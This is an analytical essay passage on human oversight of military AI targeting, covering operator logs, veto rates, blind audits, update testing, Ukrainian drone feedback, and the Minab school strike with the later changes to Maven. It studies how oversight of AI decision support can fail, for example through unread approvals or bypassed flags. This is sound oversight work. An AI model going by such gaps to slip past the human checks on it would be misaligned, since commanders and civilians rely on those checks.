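An aircraft's flight recorder is a good model because it stores data automatically and the crew can't edit it afterwards. The navy's version should include a copy of the screen, since the software may have held data that the operator never saw. It should also record the weather, because reviewers would need it to find out whether the system is less accurate in bad conditions. In March 2026, Military Times cited Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy overall but less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are probably out of date.

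The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in. The coastguard can identify its own drone, but after a missile destroys a building, investigators may never learn who was inside. The entry should then be "unknown", so that nobody counts the strike as a success.

### Measuring judgment from a log

A log of approvals can't show whether operators exercised judgment, because the entries are the same whether they studied each proposal or clicked without reading. Under veto control, where the gun fires unless the operator stops it, the entry is the same whether the operator carefully decided to let it fire or was absent.

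The time operators spend on proposals is useful to know, but an average can hide whether they slow down for doubtful cases. Suppose one operator spends 12 seconds on every proposal. Another spends 6 seconds on the three quarters that are clear and 30 on the quarter in which the sensors disagree. Both average 12 seconds. Reviewers should compare times for easy and hard proposals, and count the decisions made too quickly for the operator to have read the evidence.

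Veto rates are also ambiguous. If a crew's rate falls from 4% to 1%, the software may have improved or the crew may have stopped checking its proposals. Comparing operators who see similar proposals is more informative. If eleven of twelve operators veto between 3% and 5% of proposals and the twelfth vetoes 0.2%, someone should find out why. Commanders shouldn't set a target rate, because operators could meet it by vetoing at random.

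The best of these measures is a later check of a random sample of cases. An analyst who hasn't been told the operator's decision judges each case from a copy of the operator's screen, then judges it again with everything the navy has since learned. If the analyst also approves a wrong attack at first, the evidence on the screen was probably at fault. If the analyst rejects it from the screen alone, the operator may have needed more time or training. If 6 of 200 sampled approvals were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. The sample should also include vetoed proposals and objects that the software never flagged.

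### From the log to the developer

A crew that meets the coastguard's drone twice a year may attribute both cases to bad luck. If ten ships send their records to one office, someone there will see 20 cases and notice the pattern. The office can send the developer the original radar data, which is more useful for finding the fault than a sailor's description.

Someone on each ship has to decide which cases to send. The navy could give this job to a responsible-AI officer who knows the system, doesn't approve attacks, and can contact the central office without the captain's permission. Sailors also need a way to report their own mistakes without automatic punishment, as airline pilots can under confidential reporting schemes. Otherwise, the navy will mostly receive reports of faults that don't embarrass anyone.

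At a UN meeting in Geneva in June, Bode (2026), who led the AutoPractices project, recommended that people who use a system be able to challenge its output and send feedback to those who worked on it earlier. Bode added that this feedback works only in an organisation that is open to it. Bode also recommended that armed forces keep consistent records that convey knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command. These are sensible recommendations, but a record can exist for years without reaching the people who need it, as happened with the Patriot's test results.

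### Fast fixes and slow tests

If the developer retrains the gun's software on images of coastguard drones, the new version might label some attackers as coastguard drones, so testers have to rerun the old cases as well as the new one. Directive 3000.09 requires such regression tests after changes to a weapon's software, to check that critical safety features still work. But the directive's design rules don't seem to cover Maven and other free-standing decision-support systems.

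Automated tests may take a night, but tests with people take much longer. If the navy repeated the 432 hours of simulator watches for every weekly update, it would need about 22,500 operator hours a year. It could reserve the full test for major changes and check other updates with the automated tests and a short session with a few operators.

Releasing an update to one ship first can reveal faults that the tests missed. If a new fault affects one proposal in 1,000, the ship has a 38% chance of encountering it during a four-hour watch with 480 proposals, and a 99% chance over ten such watches. The crew may not recognise the fault, though, so an independent analyst should check a sample of the proposals. Where the threat allows, the gun should be under approval control during this trial.

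Waiting for a test is also risky, because every other ship still has the old fault. The navy can reduce that risk by warning crews on the day it confirms the problem. The warning might read, "Version 3.2 can label coastguard drones as hostile. Call the coastguard before engaging a single slow drone near the coast."

When the fix arrives, crews need to know what the software used to do, what it does now and what they should do differently. A few practice cases would show whether they can predict the new behaviour. Informing and testing everyone is harder when a system has many users. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. If 95% of users read a notice about a change, more than 5,000 would still expect the old behaviour.

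### Ukrainian units and drone makers

Ukrainian units often deal directly with the companies that make their drones. When Russian jamming defeats a radio, pilots notice within a flight or two, and the maker has a strong reason to change the radio or the software quickly. A long approval process could leave the unit with drones that no longer work.

This exchange probably improves performance more than control, because people mainly report the failures they see. A pilot whose drone misses a truck can report it to the maker that day. If a drone loses its video link and hits a civilian van, the pilot may never find out, and the maker may not either.

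Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. This is their own account, and it doesn't fit Kokhanovskyy's story of ten drones that attacked near Bakhmut without contact. A maker could provide better evidence by sorting a year's updates into those that help a drone reach its target and those that help the pilot identify, stop or redirect an attack. Testers could then check whether pilots using the latest version stop more wrong attacks than pilots using an older one.

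### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

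The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence for an American strike based on old data is strong. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The school had once been part of a naval base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images to show that the school had been walled off since 2015 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

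The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

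Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform also contained repeated general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If so, a better display alone would not have prevented the strike. A stronger safeguard would remove a target from the list as soon as an analyst raised a doubt, and keep it off until a named person had checked it with fresh evidence. It is unclear whether any such rule existed. In July, US Senator Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns and how the military reviews a target after someone raises one.

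The pace of the attack made checking harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces and their Israeli allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

Analysts could have checked most of the first day's fixed targets before the war. If it takes half an hour to compare a target's entry with a recent image, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The half hour is a guess, and some sites would take far longer. Still, the Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists, so lack of time seems a weak excuse for using a record about ten years out of date.

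### What part did AI play?

The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets for the operation, ranked them by importance and gave their precise coordinates. The US version ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. But a former senior defence official warned the newspaper against concluding that Maven or generative AI was involved in the school strike, because the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and the site was probably already on a list.

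Other reports disagree about how much to blame the software. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans instead. Both accounts could be true, because software can recommend a site from an entry that people failed to correct. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticises the public debate for focusing on whether an AI mistook the school for a military target, since AI is only one part of the targeting process.

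The answer affects what designers should fix. If Maven misread a recent image, it needs a better model. If it passed on an old entry, a more accurate image classifier would not have helped, but a rule against using unchecked entries might have saved the school.

The military's investigation could settle this, but the Pentagon had still not published it by late October. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment after a strike. For notable strikes, this almost always includes a third stage in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that stage by early July and that Central Command had "locked down" interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. A US official replied that an independent investigation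 was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

An independent inquiry makes sense, but commanders kept launching strikes while they waited for it. The US Air Force runs separate safety and legal investigations after serious crashes, so it can prevent another crash before anyone settles who was to blame. Central Command could similarly have told every targeting team within days which kind of database entry had failed.

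### The changes to Maven

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

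These changes address the reported causes of the Minab strike, but Maven still can't correct the official databases, so the same error can appear in the next plan unless a person updates the entry. The published summary mentions no test of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how many outdated targets the changes catch.

A test could use 1,000 old target entries from places the developers haven't worked on, including 10 sites that have since become schools or clinics. If Maven flagged 8 of the 10, along with 90 valid targets, analysts would need 49 hours to check all 98 sites at half an hour each. That time seems worth spending to find eight schools and clinics. But if commanders bypass the flags to save time, as they reportedly did in February, the software could pass the test and still protect nobody. Testers should therefore also count how many flagged sites commanders approve without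 a fresh check.

The number of civilians harmed is a better measure of success, though harder to interpret. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early US military use of AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the military began using it, with no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. The increase doesn't prove that AI caused it, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time. Investigators could make a fairer comparison if the military recorded which strikes used AI and what people checked before each one.

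In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Hudson argues that the military also needs a clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions when failures exceed an agreed level and resumes once it understands the problem. Copying that rule exactly could delay a repair such as the September changes, and stopping every strike would be hard to accept during a war. A narrower rule could suspend attacks on every target with the same weakness, such as an entry that nobody had checked against a recent image, and allow attacks on the rest of the list. Someone outside the command running the war should decide when to lift the suspension, since that command has the most to gain from lifting it early.
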